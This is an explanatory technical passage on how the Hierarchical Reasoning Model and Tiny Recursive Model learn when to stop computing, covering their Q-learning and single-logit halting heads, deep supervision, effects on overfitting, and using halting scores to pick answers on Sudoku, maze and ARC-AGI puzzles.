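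Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The model must mark the shortest route, which is always more than 110 cells long. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found a flaw in how TRM's code prepares the training data. A maze can have several shortest routes, and the answer key picks one by a fixed tie-breaking rule. The code adds rotated and flipped copies of the mazes and transforms their routes in the same way, but the transformed routes often break that rule. When Glass and colleagues recomputed the routes, TRM's accuracy reached 94.5% at its best point in training, compared with the published 85.3%.

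In ARC-AGI, each task gives two or three pairs of colored grids that show a hidden transformation, and the solver gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), HRM trains on the example pairs from the tasks it will be tested on, but not on the test answers. A learned code attached to each grid identifies the task, and HRM doesn't read the example pairs when it answers. It solves 1,000 transformed copies of each test grid, undoes the transformations in its answers, and submits the two most common results.

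| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau published these figures. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

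Both papers also compare their models with language models of 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored zero on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard and 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, well above both small models. The comparison doesn't cover the language models of late 2026, and it was uneven in 2025 because the small models were trained separately on each kind of puzzle, while the language models were general-purpose systems.

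### One segment of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM carries two hidden states, a low-level state L and a high-level state H. Each has one vector of 512 numbers for every cell of the grid, plus at least one extra position at the front. Two networks of four Transformer layers each update them:

L ← f_L(L + H + x)

H ← f_H(H + L)

where x is the encoded puzzle. In the inner loop, the low-level network runs twice while H stays the same. The high-level network then runs once. The outer loop does all this twice, so the order of updates is L, L, H, L, L, H. An output layer converts the final H into an answer for every cell. These six recurrent steps, or 24 layers of computation, make up one segment.

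Wang and colleagues took the idea of a fast and a slow state from the brain. They also used two states because the state of an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle early, after which further steps change little. In HRM, each new H changes the state the low-level network settles toward.

Only the last update of L and the last update of H carry gradient. Training treats everything before them as constant, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues justify this with a result about fixed points. For example, the update h ← 0.5h + w has the fixed point h = 2w, so the true derivative with respect to w is 2. If only the last step carries gradient, the old h counts as a constant and the derivative is 1, which has the right sign but half the right size. The true derivative is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, and the one-step gradient keeps only the first term.

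The argument depends on the state having reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that it has, since the model takes only four steps before the two that gradients pass through. Even in Wang and colleagues' plots, which used more steps per segment, the states were still changing.

### One segment of the Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the two states a simpler interpretation. The high-level state is the current answer in encoded form, since the output layer can decode it at any time, and the low-level state is working memory. TRM calls them y and z, and updates both with one network of two layers:

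z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The input includes the puzzle x only when the network updates z, which distinguishes that job from updating y. Each segment runs this seven-step cycle three times, for 21 steps and 42 layers of computation. The first two cycles run without gradients and serve only to improve y and z. Training backpropagates through all seven steps of the third.

This removes the need to assume a fixed point. It takes more memory than the one-step gradient, but it raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%. The other simplifications also helped or did no harm. Accuracy was lower with separate networks for y and z (82.4%, with twice the parameters), with a single state (71.9%), and with z split into six separate states (77.6%).

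### Carrying the state from segment to segment

Both models train with deep supervision. After each segment, the training code computes the loss against the correct answer, updates the weights, and passes the two states to the next segment without gradients. A puzzle can go through at most 16 segments, which amounts to 384 layers of computation in HRM and 672 in TRM. Because no gradient flows from one segment back to the previous one, each segment is trained to give a correct answer but not to produce a state that helps the next segment.

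A training batch has 768 slots with one puzzle in each, and every training step runs one segment on all of them. When the model stops working on a puzzle, a new one takes its slot and starts from the initial states. A batch can therefore contain puzzles at different stages, and a finished puzzle can be replaced before the others are done. The weights also change between segments, so each segment of a puzzle runs on a slightly different network from the one before.

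The repeated segments seem to matter more than the two-level design. ARC Prize found that raising HRM's limit from one segment to two increased its ARC-AGI-1 score by 13 percentage points, and that raising it to eight doubled the score. Replacing HRM's two networks with an ordinary Transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level network and gave the low-level one eight layers instead of four. This model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

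### Two values: halt and continue

HRM's halting head uses the high-level state at the end of each segment to compute two scores between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. Wang and colleagues train the head with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will follow from each available action.

Halting earns a reward of 1 if every cell of the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns nothing by itself, but it leads to another segment, where the model can halt or continue again. The targets for the two scores follow from this:

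- The halt target is 1 if the present answer is exactly correct, and 0 if it isn't.
- The continue target is the larger of the two scores at the next segment. If the step budget is used up, it is the next segment's halt score alone.

A cross-entropy loss trains each score to match its target. A slightly modified copy of the HRM code on Hugging Face adds these two losses to the prediction loss at half weight.

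During training, the model stops working on a puzzle when its halt score exceeds its continue score, or after 16 segments at the latest. To expose the model to longer runs, the training code sometimes, with a small probability, draws a random minimum between 2 and 16 segments, and the model can't stop before reaching it. Otherwise the minimum is one segment.

In the Hugging Face copy, that probability is 10%, and the code makes a new draw at every segment. A puzzle that would otherwise stop after its first segment therefore has a 10% chance of continuing, but it usually stops after the second because the code draws again. A minimum of 12, for example, rarely keeps a puzzle running for 12 segments, so exploration adds far fewer segments than the range from 2 to 16 suggests.

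The code also starts the halting head with all its weights at zero and both biases at −5, so both scores begin at about 0.007. The model halts early only if the halt score is strictly larger than the other, so an untrained model uses its full budget of segments. Graves's positive bias instead made an untrained network stop after about two steps.

### Two segments with numbers

Suppose a model's Sudoku solution still has wrong cells after the first segment and is correct after the second. For simplicity, this example ignores the small change in the weights between the two segments.

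| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer exactly correct? | No | Yes |
| Halt score | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Continue score | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Halt target | 0 | 1 |
| Continue target | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Decision | Continue | Halt |

After segment 1, the continue score of 0.6 is higher than the halt score of 0.2, so the model continues to segment 2. The halt target is 0 because the answer is wrong. The continue target is 0.7, the larger of the two scores at segment 2. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is the score minus the target. The gradient is 0.2 for halting and −0.1 for continuing, so training lowers the halt score and raises the continue score.

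After segment 2, the halt score is higher, so the model stops working on the puzzle unless the random minimum requires more segments. The halt target is now 1. Suppose a third segment would give scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The continue target is then the higher of the two, 0.8. Both scores are 0.3 below their targets, so training pushes them up equally at this point, but the halt score has the higher target.

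The difference between the targets matters because the reward gives the model no reason to stop early. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model halts now or ten segments later, so if a solved puzzle stays solved, a perfect estimate would give both halting and continuing a value of 1. The decision then depends on how far each score falls below 1. The halt score has a target of exactly 1. The continue score's target is another score, which is always less than 1 because it comes from a sigmoid, so the continue score probably ends up slightly lower and the model stops.

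The reverse happens with a puzzle that the model will never solve. The true value of both actions is 0, but only the halt score has a target of exactly 0. The continue score probably stays slightly higher, so the model keeps going until it reaches its step limit. In both cases, comparing the two scores is nearly the same as testing whether the current answer is correct.

### Why the continue target needs a second forward pass

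The continue target for one segment depends on the scores at the next, so the training code has to run the next segment before it can compute the loss and update the weights. In the example, it runs segment 2 only to get the larger score there, 0.7.

The code then throws away everything else from this look-ahead. If the puzzle continues, the next training step runs segment 2 again with the updated weights. If the puzzle halts, a new puzzle takes its slot, so the old puzzle's segment 2 runs only in the look-ahead. Either way, each training step needs two forward passes instead of one. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the extra pass appears in HRM's released code but not in its paper.

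The look-ahead carries no gradient, so it less than doubles the computation needed for training. By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass through a step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If one forward step is one unit, an HRM training step then takes about 10 units, six for the six forward steps and four for the two backward steps. The look-ahead adds another 6, or 60%.

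Q-learning is also known to be unstable when a neural network makes the estimates, because the targets depend on the network's own changing outputs. Researchers often stabilize it by storing past experience and computing the targets with an older copy of the network, but HRM does neither. Wang and colleagues argue that HRM's normalization layers and optimizer keep the weights bounded, and they cite theoretical work that found Q-learning can converge under such conditions.

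### One logit for correctness

TRM drops the continue score. Its halting head outputs a single logit, which a sigmoid would convert to a halting score, and is trained to predict whether the current answer is exactly correct. The target is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, including a Sudoku with 80 of its 81 cells right. TRM stops working on a puzzle when the logit is above 0, which corresponds to an estimated probability above one half that the answer is correct.

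In the example, TRM's logit is −1.39 after the first segment (a probability of 0.2) and 0.85 after the second (a probability of 0.7). Like HRM, TRM continues after the first segment and stops after the second, but its targets can be computed from the answer key alone, without look-ahead or the network's own estimates.

The two rules can still disagree. Suppose the current answer has an estimated 60% chance of being correct, and one more segment would raise that to 90%. TRM stops, while HRM would continue if its continue score accurately predicted the improvement.

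On Sudoku-Extreme, TRM scored 87.4% with the single logit and one forward pass per training step, and 86.1% with HRM's Q-learning rule and two passes. Jolicoeur-Martineau sees no significant difference between them, which is sensible because results vary between training runs. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice with the same settings, and the final weights scored 70.0% in one run and 84.6% in the other, although the best weights from each run scored only 0.3 points apart. The experiment supports the claim that the continue score is unnecessary on this puzzle, but it doesn't show that removing it improves accuracy.

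### Both evaluations run all 16 segments

Wang and colleagues' released code uses the halting mechanism only in training, although they write that it determines when the model stops and returns its answer. Ge and colleagues noticed that the evaluation code ignores the halting scores and runs the maximum number of segments. According to a comment in the Hugging Face copy, this is so that all the puzzles in a batch finish together.

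TRM also runs every segment at inference, without the halting head, to get as many answers right as possible, according to *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), a follow-up that adds random noise to TRM's states. Glass and colleagues also ran all 16 segments for their main results.

The scores in both papers therefore come from a fixed amount of computation, the same for an easy Sudoku as for a hard one. The halting rule can affect those scores only through training, where it determines how soon a new puzzle replaces the current one in a slot. We can't tell from either paper's headline scores whether the models could stop early in use without losing accuracy.

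### Where the halting head reads the state

HRM and TRM make one halting decision for the whole grid, although their state has a vector for every cell. They compute this decision from only the vector at the first position, which doesn't correspond to any cell of the puzzle. In HRM's ARC-AGI setup, that position holds the learned code that identifies the task. The layers mix information between positions, so the network can learn to gather evidence about the whole grid there. The gradient of the halting loss flows back through this position into the shared network, so training the model to judge its answer also changes how it computes that answer.

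Other models average the state over many positions, as *RecurTrace* does over the prompt. *CosmicFish-HRM* (Lakkapragada, 2026) puts an HRM-style loop inside a language model with 83 million parameters and computes the halt and continue scores from the average of the high-level state.

Averaging works less well for puzzles, where one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Both of these halting heads are linear (apart from a final sigmoid in *RecurTrace*), so averaging the states gives the same result as computing a logit for each position and averaging the logits. If three cells have logits of 4, 5 and −2, the average is 2.3, which suggests stopping even though one cell is probably wrong. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) instead uses a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest logit, here −2. This matches the halting target, which is whether every cell is correct. It also blocks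 the gradient between the halting head and the state, so the head learns to predict whether answers are correct without influencing them.

Glass and colleagues changed which numbers in the vector the halting head reads. Their model replaces y and z with one state whose 512 channels are running averages of the network's outputs. The fastest channel holds only the latest output, while the slowest replaces 1/49 of its value at each step. The output layer and the halting head read only the slower half of the channels, so a result has to persist over several steps before it can affect the answer or the decision to stop.

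With the slow channels, this model averaged 91.2% on Sudoku-Extreme over two training runs (90.3% and 92.1%). When both heads read every channel, it averaged 86.9% over two runs (83.4% and 90.5%), so the ranges overlapped. The experiment changed both heads together and ran all 16 segments at test time, so it is evidence about how the model learns and reads out its answers, but it doesn't show that slow channels improve stopping decisions.

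### How the rules differ from Graves's method and PonderNet

The table applies the three questions from the beginning to all four methods.

| | Graves | PonderNet | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the stopping decision read? | Halting scores from the hidden state, added up until they reach 0.99 | A halting score from the hidden state, used as the probability of stopping now | A halt score and a continue score from the high-level state | One logit from the answer state |
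| How do the steps produce the answer? | Weighted average over the steps | Output of the step at which the network stops | Answer of the last segment | Answer of the last segment |
| What trains the decision? | Prediction loss of the averaged output, plus the ponder cost | Average of the steps' prediction losses, plus the divergence from a prior | Reward of 1 for halting on a correct answer | Whether the present answer is exactly correct |

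HRM and TRM do not average over their steps. Graves averaged the outputs, and Banino and colleagues averaged the losses, to give the halting scores a gradient. HRM and TRM don't need an average because their halting scores are predictions with their own targets. They decide to stop by comparing two numbers, and no gradient has to pass through that comparison.

Neither model's loss includes a ponder cost, a prior on the number of steps or any other term that grows with the number of segments. The designer sets a maximum of 16 segments, and TRM stops earlier only if it predicts that its answer is correct. Lakkapragada's language model departs from HRM by adding 0.01 times the average number of steps to the loss. This term uses the actual step count, which has no gradient, so it is unclear how it could train the halting head.

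Learning when to stop without a penalty on computation time requires an answer key that determines whether an entire answer is right. Puzzles have such a key, but ordinary text usually doesn't, because many continuations are acceptable. The language models that come closest to this approach, Ouro in its second training stage and *RecurTrace*, rely instead on improvements in the prediction loss, so both need a hand-set threshold for how large an improvement has to be.

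## What does halting do during training?

HRM and TRM don't halt early during testing, so halting mainly determines how long training stays on one puzzle before moving to the next. This can greatly affect accuracy when there are few training puzzles.

### Slots in the batch

Each training update runs one segment for each of the 768 slots in the batch. When the model halts on a puzzle, a new puzzle takes its slot. The table shows two slots over four updates. The model halts on puzzle A after one segment and on puzzle B after three.

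| Training update | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, segment 1 | B, segment 1 |
| 2 | C, segment 1 | B, segment 2 |
| 3 | D, segment 1 | B, segment 3 |
| 4 | D, segment 2 | E, segment 1 |

The two slots work on five puzzles in four updates. If every puzzle had to run for 16 segments, the slots would still hold puzzles A and B at update 16.

Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that HRM's training on Sudoku-Extreme averages fewer than two segments per puzzle. The Sudoku training runs by Glass and colleagues had 65,104 updates with 768 slots, or about 50 million segments. A run of that length would cover about 3.1 million puzzles at 16 segments each, or 25 million at two segments each. At two segments, about 384 slots would receive a new puzzle at every update, whereas the fixed rule would train on the same 768 puzzles for 16 updates in a row.

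The training set contains only about a million puzzles, including the shuffled copies, so training under the fixed rule would still go through it about three times. Each copy gets about 50 segments of training under either rule, but halting spreads them over about 25 visits of two segments instead of three visits of 16.

Halting also gives hard puzzles a larger share of training. Suppose nine in ten puzzles are easy and stop after one segment, while the tenth is hard and runs for 11. The hard puzzles then take up 11 of every 20 segments, or 55%. If every puzzle ran for the same number of segments, they would take up 10%.

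### Removing or replacing the halting rule

Jolicoeur-Martineau tried training TRM without its halting rule and found that accuracy on new puzzles "dropped significantly", but gives no figure. The description could mean either that every puzzle ran for 16 segments or that training stopped on each puzzle as soon as the answer was correct. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to the model spending too much time on the same examples, which fits the first reading better.

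Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tested both possibilities with a TRM-style model on Sudoku-Extreme.

| When training leaves a puzzle | Exact accuracy on test puzzles |
|---|---|
| Always after 16 segments | 75.4% |
| When the learned halting head says to stop | 84.8% |
| When the answer is correct (oracle halting) | 13.6% |

They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version. In five training runs of the version with the learned head, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

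Accuracy on the training puzzles, however, fell from 99.3% without halting to 82.2% with the learned head. The model without halting had clearly overfit, since it had learned nearly all of its training puzzles but solved only about three-quarters of new ones. Giving each training puzzle fewer segments may explain part of the drop in training accuracy, but it can't explain the better result on new puzzles.

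Huang and colleagues also trained a halting head without using it to stop early. This also reduced overfitting, compared with a model that had no halting head and never stopped early. So at least some of the benefit comes from learning to judge the answer rather than from moving on to another puzzle.

Halting matters less in some other settings. Wang and colleagues trained HRM with and without halting on 3.8 million distinct Sudoku puzzles instead of 1,000, and found similar accuracy. This would be expected if halting mainly limits overfitting, since a model can't easily memorize millions of puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize found that training with halting beat training with a fixed 16 segments by only a few percentage points.

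But halting doesn't eliminate overfitting. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM with its usual halting rule, accuracy on new Sudokus averaged 88.3% at its best and fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while training accuracy kept rising.

### Why would halting reduce overfitting?

Jolicoeur-Martineau explains halting as a way to show the model a wide range of puzzles instead of repeating the same ones. A low limit on the number of segments also makes the model move on quickly, but ARC Prize found that HRM did much worse when training allowed only one or two segments per puzzle than when it allowed eight or more, so some puzzles evidently need more segments.

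Huang and colleagues add that halting prevents overfitting on easy puzzles and leaves more training for the hard ones. This explains why a variable number of segments could be better than any fixed number. But it also implies that oracle halting should work very well, because it never uses a segment on a puzzle the model has already solved.

The result for oracle halting is more surprising because TRM's halting head learns to predict whether the current answer is correct, which is the same information the oracle uses. A perfect halting head would stop at the same steps as the oracle. The learned head's advantage must therefore come either from stopping earlier or later than the oracle would, or from the effect of its loss on the rest of the network.

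With oracle halting, the average number of segments fell to nearly one. A plausible explanation is that once the network has memorized a training puzzle well enough to answer it in the first segment, training on that puzzle stops immediately, and the network gets no further practice at revising its answer. As it memorizes more puzzles, it trains less on later segments. A learned head would take longer to halt, because it first has to become confident that the answer is right.

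This probably isn't the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also trained a network to answer after a single pass through 42 layers, the same depth as one of TRM's segments, and it scored 32.6%. That network differed from TRM in other ways, such as having one state instead of two, but its score suggests that a model limited to one segment can do better than 13.6%. If the oracle-trained model was still tested with 16 segments, as in the team's main experiments, it would also have had to keep its answers correct through segments it had rarely reached in training.

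HRM has a similar problem. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested a trained HRM on Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing. The model kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time. It sometimes changed a correct solution to a wrong one, and it sometimes failed to fill in the one missing cell.

Ren and Liu attribute this to a lack of practice with nearly solved puzzles. All the training puzzles are hard, and because no gradient passes between segments, each segment in effect learns to solve a hard puzzle in one go. Nearly solved states become common only late in training. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some blanks filled in, the failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. They don't name halting as a cause, but it should make the shortage worse. A solved puzzle soon leaves the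 batch, and with oracle halting the model would get none of this practice.

The remaining explanation is that the halting loss itself limits overfitting. Its gradient flows back into the shared network, which must therefore produce both the answer and states that indicate whether the answer is right. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) found that models adapted to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles generally fit them more closely when the halting loss was removed but halting stayed on. This suggests that the loss does limit how closely a network fits its data, although the closer fit was an advantage in that case because the aim was to adapt the whole model to one puzzle.

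The table compares what each explanation predicts with what happened.

| Explanation | Training a head but never stopping early | Oracle halting |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition of the same puzzle | No effect | Better than 16 segments |
| More training on hard puzzles | No effect | Better than 16 segments |
| The halting loss limits overfitting | Less overfitting | No clear prediction |
| The network needs practice on solved puzzles | No effect | Worse than 16 segments |
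| Result from Huang and colleagues | Less overfitting | Much worse than 16 segments |

None of these explanations accounts for all the results. A need for practice on solved puzzles could explain why oracle halting fails, but not why the learned head beats a fixed 16 segments, which provide the most practice. The learned head may do well because it allows more practice on solved puzzles than oracle halting but less than a fixed 16 segments. One could test the halting loss's role by blocking its gradient before it reaches the shared network, while still using the head to decide when to stop each puzzle. If most of the advantage disappeared, the loss would matter more than the stopping.

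### Repeated segments or two levels?

Halting matters in this way only because training uses repeated segments, each with its own loss and weight update. HRM introduced these segments together with its two-level design, so its headline scores don't measure the effect of either one alone.

ARC Prize's experiments on ARC-AGI-1 separated the effects of the repeated segments and the two levels, and found that the segments contributed far more. With only one segment, HRM and an ordinary Transformer of the same size performed equally well. With more segments, HRM did better, but its lead shrank as the number of segments grew. HRM also does more computation than the Transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

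Most of the benefit from repeated segments came from using them during training. ARC Prize limited a model trained with up to 16 segments to one at test time. It scored more than 15 percentage points higher than a model trained with one segment, although neither could revise its answer. Allowing more segments at test time helped less. Training on repeated segments may help because the model learns to solve each puzzle from many different partial answers, which might work like extra training data.

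On Sudoku, updating the weights between segments seems to matter. Huang and colleagues trained a single-state model in three ways, each using runs of 16 segments. The model scored 51.8% with one loss at the end of the run, 47.1% with a loss after every segment but only one weight update at the end, and 74.7% with a loss and an update after every segment. The last version makes 16 updates per run instead of one, which may explain part of its advantage.

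The value of the second state depends on the rest of the training method. Each segment in these models has 21 recurrent steps, and the gradient can pass through all of them or only the last seven.

| Training method | One state | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| No halting, gradient through 21 steps | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No halting, gradient through 7 steps | 67.2% | 75.4% |
| Learned halting | 73.9% | 84.8% |

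Two states did worse than one with the long gradient but better with the short gradient. The benefit of learned halting also depended on the number of states. With two states, halting raised the best score from 75.4% to 84.8%, but with one state it did no better than the best version without halting. Adding a halting head therefore won't necessarily give the same gain in every recurrent model.

### Graves's rule on the same Sudokus

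Sapunov's network, described earlier, uses Graves's rule on Sudoku-Extreme, with a separate halting score for each position. Training updates the weights once, after all the steps on a puzzle, then moves to a new batch. Halting therefore affects only how many steps the network takes and how much each step contributes to the answer, not how long a puzzle stays in training.

Most of the experiments used 3.8 million training puzzles. When Sapunov instead trained the network on the same 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies as TRM, it solved at least 99.6% of its training puzzles but only 6% to 8% of new ones, compared with 87.4% for TRM. Graves's rule evidently did not prevent overfitting here. This fits the idea that repeated segments and control over how long each puzzle stays in the batch are important on small datasets, but the two networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

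The network also needed memory tokens, which are extra positions placed before the puzzle's 81 cells. Each begins as a learned vector that is the same for every puzzle, and the network updates it at every step along with the cells. Attention lets the cells read from and write to these positions, so the tokens can serve as working memory. Sapunov trained three networks for each number of tokens, all with a halting bias of −3.

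| Memory tokens | Networks that learned the task | Accuracy of those networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3 | |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 55.5–55.8% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 56.6–57.9% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 56.5–57.7% |
| 32 | 3 of 3 | 54.4–57.4% |
| 64 | 2 of 3 | 54.9–56.7% |

HRM and TRM solve these Sudokus without such working memory, perhaps because they keep two vectors for each cell. Sapunov therefore limits the conclusion to networks with a single repeated layer.

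Extra memory tokens partly replaced steps. With a small, gradually rising time penalty, the average number of steps fell from 11.6 with eight tokens to 8.3 with 64. Total work did not fall, because each step processed more positions. Positions multiplied by steps came to 1,032 with eight tokens and 1,196 with 64.

### A trap at the start of training

With Graves's positive halting bias, or with a bias of 0, an untrained network stops after about two steps. Sapunov's network often failed to learn from such a start, so Sapunov recommends a bias of −3. The first halting scores are then about 0.047, and even 18 of them add up to only 0.85, so the network initially runs to its limit of 18 steps.

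With a bias of 0, every network took about five to seven steps after 3,000 updates, and most stayed stuck at very low accuracy. The gradient reaching the halting head suddenly grew by a factor of 10 to 45 in the networks that escaped, but remained close to zero for all 60,000 updates in the stuck ones. Sapunov also tested whether an unusual normalization layer caused the problem. When a standard layer replaced it, a network that had reached 50.6% solved nothing, so the problem was not specific to the unusual layer.

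Sapunov reports that more than 70% of the runs failed, but this overstates the effect of the bias. Nine of 13 runs failed, and three of those nine had no memory tokens. Without memory tokens, the network also failed at a bias of −3. Six of the ten runs with memory tokens failed.

Networks may also stop early partly because they have failed to learn the task. The networks without memory tokens averaged only 7.8 steps, although they started at 18 and had no penalty for taking more steps. The networks that learned the task with 8 to 32 tokens averaged about 17 or more. If later steps don't improve the answer, giving them weight does little to reduce the training loss.

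The two recommendations suit different settings. Graves usually allowed up to 100 steps for each item in a sequence, so an untrained network that ran to the limit could use 50 times as much computation as one that took two steps. In Sapunov's network, a deep start uses at most nine times as much computation, and the task needs many steps. The negative bias seems the better choice for a task like that with a low step limit.

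Sapunov's adaptive networks gave more consistent results than networks with a fixed 18 steps, but they were not always more accurate. The three adaptive networks scored between 56.5% and 57.7%, while the three fixed ones scored 44.9%, 52.0% and 63.4%. The adaptive networks in this comparison used nearly all of their 18 steps, so their consistency can't come from stopping early. It more likely comes from averaging over the steps.

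## What is the learned halting signal good for at test time?

HRM and TRM learn a halting score but don't use it at test time, so their published results don't show how useful it would be. Researchers have since used the score to stop a run early and to choose among several answers to the same puzzle. Choosing among answers this way has raised accuracy a great deal, but only on puzzles where the score reliably separates right answers from wrong ones.

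### Stopping a single run early

Wang and colleagues found similar accuracy with and without learned halting when they trained HRM on 3.8 million Sudokus. As they raised the maximum number of segments, models with learned halting kept using a low, stable number on average, while models without it always ran the maximum. They present these results as curves and don't specify whether the averages come from training or testing.

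They also found that a model trained with at most eight segments solved more Sudokus when it could run for 16. Extra segments hardly helped on ARC-AGI, which they attribute to those puzzles needing only a few transformations.

Ge and colleagues tested two rules for using HRM's learned halting at test time. The first stopped HRM when its halt score passed a threshold. The second stopped it when the sigmoid of the halt logit minus the continue logit passed a threshold, which is HRM's own rule when the threshold is 0.5. After varying both thresholds, they concluded that halting did not improve performance and that running every segment gave the best results. HRM still solved some difficult puzzles in very few segments.

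These findings are compatible, because stopping early can save much of the computation while losing a little accuracy. Suppose the model stops after two segments on 600 of 1,000 puzzles and runs all 16 on the rest, for an average of 7.6 segments per puzzle. If six of the 600 early answers are wrong and later segments would correct four of them, running all 16 segments on every puzzle would add 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and more than double the computation. This result would fit both Wang and colleagues' description of the loss as minimal and Ge and colleagues' finding that the full run scores best.

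As with looped language models, the time saved also depends on how the software handles batches. Ge and colleagues' evaluation kept each batch running until the model had halted on every puzzle in it.

*Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) reports that a TRM trained on Sudoku-Extreme, late in training, solved 84.7% of the puzzles and halted after an average of 4.4 segments out of a possible 16. If the unsolved puzzles all ran to the limit, they used more than half of the computation, and the solved ones needed only about 2.3 segments each. A more accurate halting head wouldn't eliminate the computation used on unsolved puzzles, since its score should stay low as long as the answer is wrong.

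### The first run to halt

A trained TRM always gives the same answer to the same grid, but separately trained copies often fail on different puzzles, and rotating the grids often changes which puzzles a single copy fails on. Dillon trained three TRMs and ran each on four rotations of every Sudoku, giving 12 runs per puzzle. The usual way to combine such runs is to average their predicted probabilities for each cell. Dillon instead took the answer from whichever run halted first.

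| Method | Exact accuracy | Segments per puzzle, summed over runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 85.0% | 16 |
| Average of three models | 88.5% | 48 |
| Average of 12 runs | 91.5% | 192 |
| First of 12 runs to halt | 97.2% | 18.5 |

Averaging the predictions of several runs can give a wrong answer even when one run has found the solution. Suppose one run gives the right digit for a cell a probability of 0.9, while two stuck runs each give it 0.1 and the same wrong digit 0.8. The average then favors the wrong digit. But the stuck runs probably have low halting scores, so the run with the solution is likely to halt first.

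The tenfold saving comes from stopping early, since the averaged runs all continued for 16 segments. For 86.3% of the puzzles, at least one of the 12 runs halted after its first segment, so together they used 12 segments, fewer than the 16 in a single full run.

Dillon interprets speed as a sign of confidence. The answers were right for 99.2% of the puzzles on which a run halted immediately, but for only 78% of those that took eight steps or more. However, a run halts only when its halting score passes one half, so the first run to halt is both fast and high-scoring. Dillon didn't compare taking the first run to halt with letting every run finish and choosing the highest score, so the experiment can't show that speed adds information beyond the score. A run halted immediately on 86.3% of puzzles, and 0.8% of those answers were wrong. These errors amount to about 0.7% of all puzzles, or a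 quarter of the 2.8% that the method got wrong.

Running 12 copies requires training three models. Dillon therefore also trained a single TRM with four different starting values for its working memory. After each segment, only the version with the lowest prediction loss contributed to the gradient. Each training update took four times as much computation, but at test time the model needs only one starting value. It solved 96.9% of the puzzles, compared with 85.5% for an ordinary TRM. The gain comes from selecting the lowest-loss version during training, not from using the halting score to choose an answer.

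### Adding noise and choosing by halting score

A single trained network can also produce many different answers if its hidden state receives random noise. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* introduces PTRM, which adds noise to TRM's working memory before every segment. PTRM runs up to 100 such trajectories per puzzle and returns the answer with the highest halting score, without retraining. On Sudoku-Extreme, this raised accuracy from 87.28% to 98.75%, but running 100 trajectories of 64 segments takes 400 times as much computation as TRM's usual 16 segments.

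*Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026) used the halting score while the trajectories were still running. It ran 16 trajectories per puzzle and added noise to both of TRM's states. After every cycle (a third of a segment), it multiplied each trajectory's weight by a power of its halting score. On Sudoku the power was 0.25, so a score of 0.9 multiplied the weight by 0.97 and a score of 0.1 multiplied it by 0.56. When a few trajectories held most of the weight, the method copied them and dropped those with little weight. At the end, it returned the answer with the most weight.

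This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 85.9% to 98.0%. But simply running all 16 trajectories independently and choosing the one with the highest final score reached 98.1%, so the continual reweighting was unnecessary on these puzzles.

The table compares ways of choosing an answer. The rows with 16 trajectories come from Corbett and colleagues and the others from *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any trajectory was right, so it shows the best score any way of choosing could reach. PPBench (Pencil Puzzle Bench) is a collection of logic puzzles such as Nurikabe and Tapa. The two teams trained on different selections from it, so their scores aren't comparable.

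| Puzzles | Trajectories | TRM without noise | Most common answer | Highest halting score | Any trajectory right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 16 | 85.9% | 96.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| PPBench | 16 | 62.5% | 67.7% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| PPBench | 100 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Queens on a 16 × 16 board | 20 | 48.1% | 43.1% | 75.5% | 82.1% |
| Maze-Hard | 16 | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
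| Maze-Hard | 100 | 83.8% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 95.7% |

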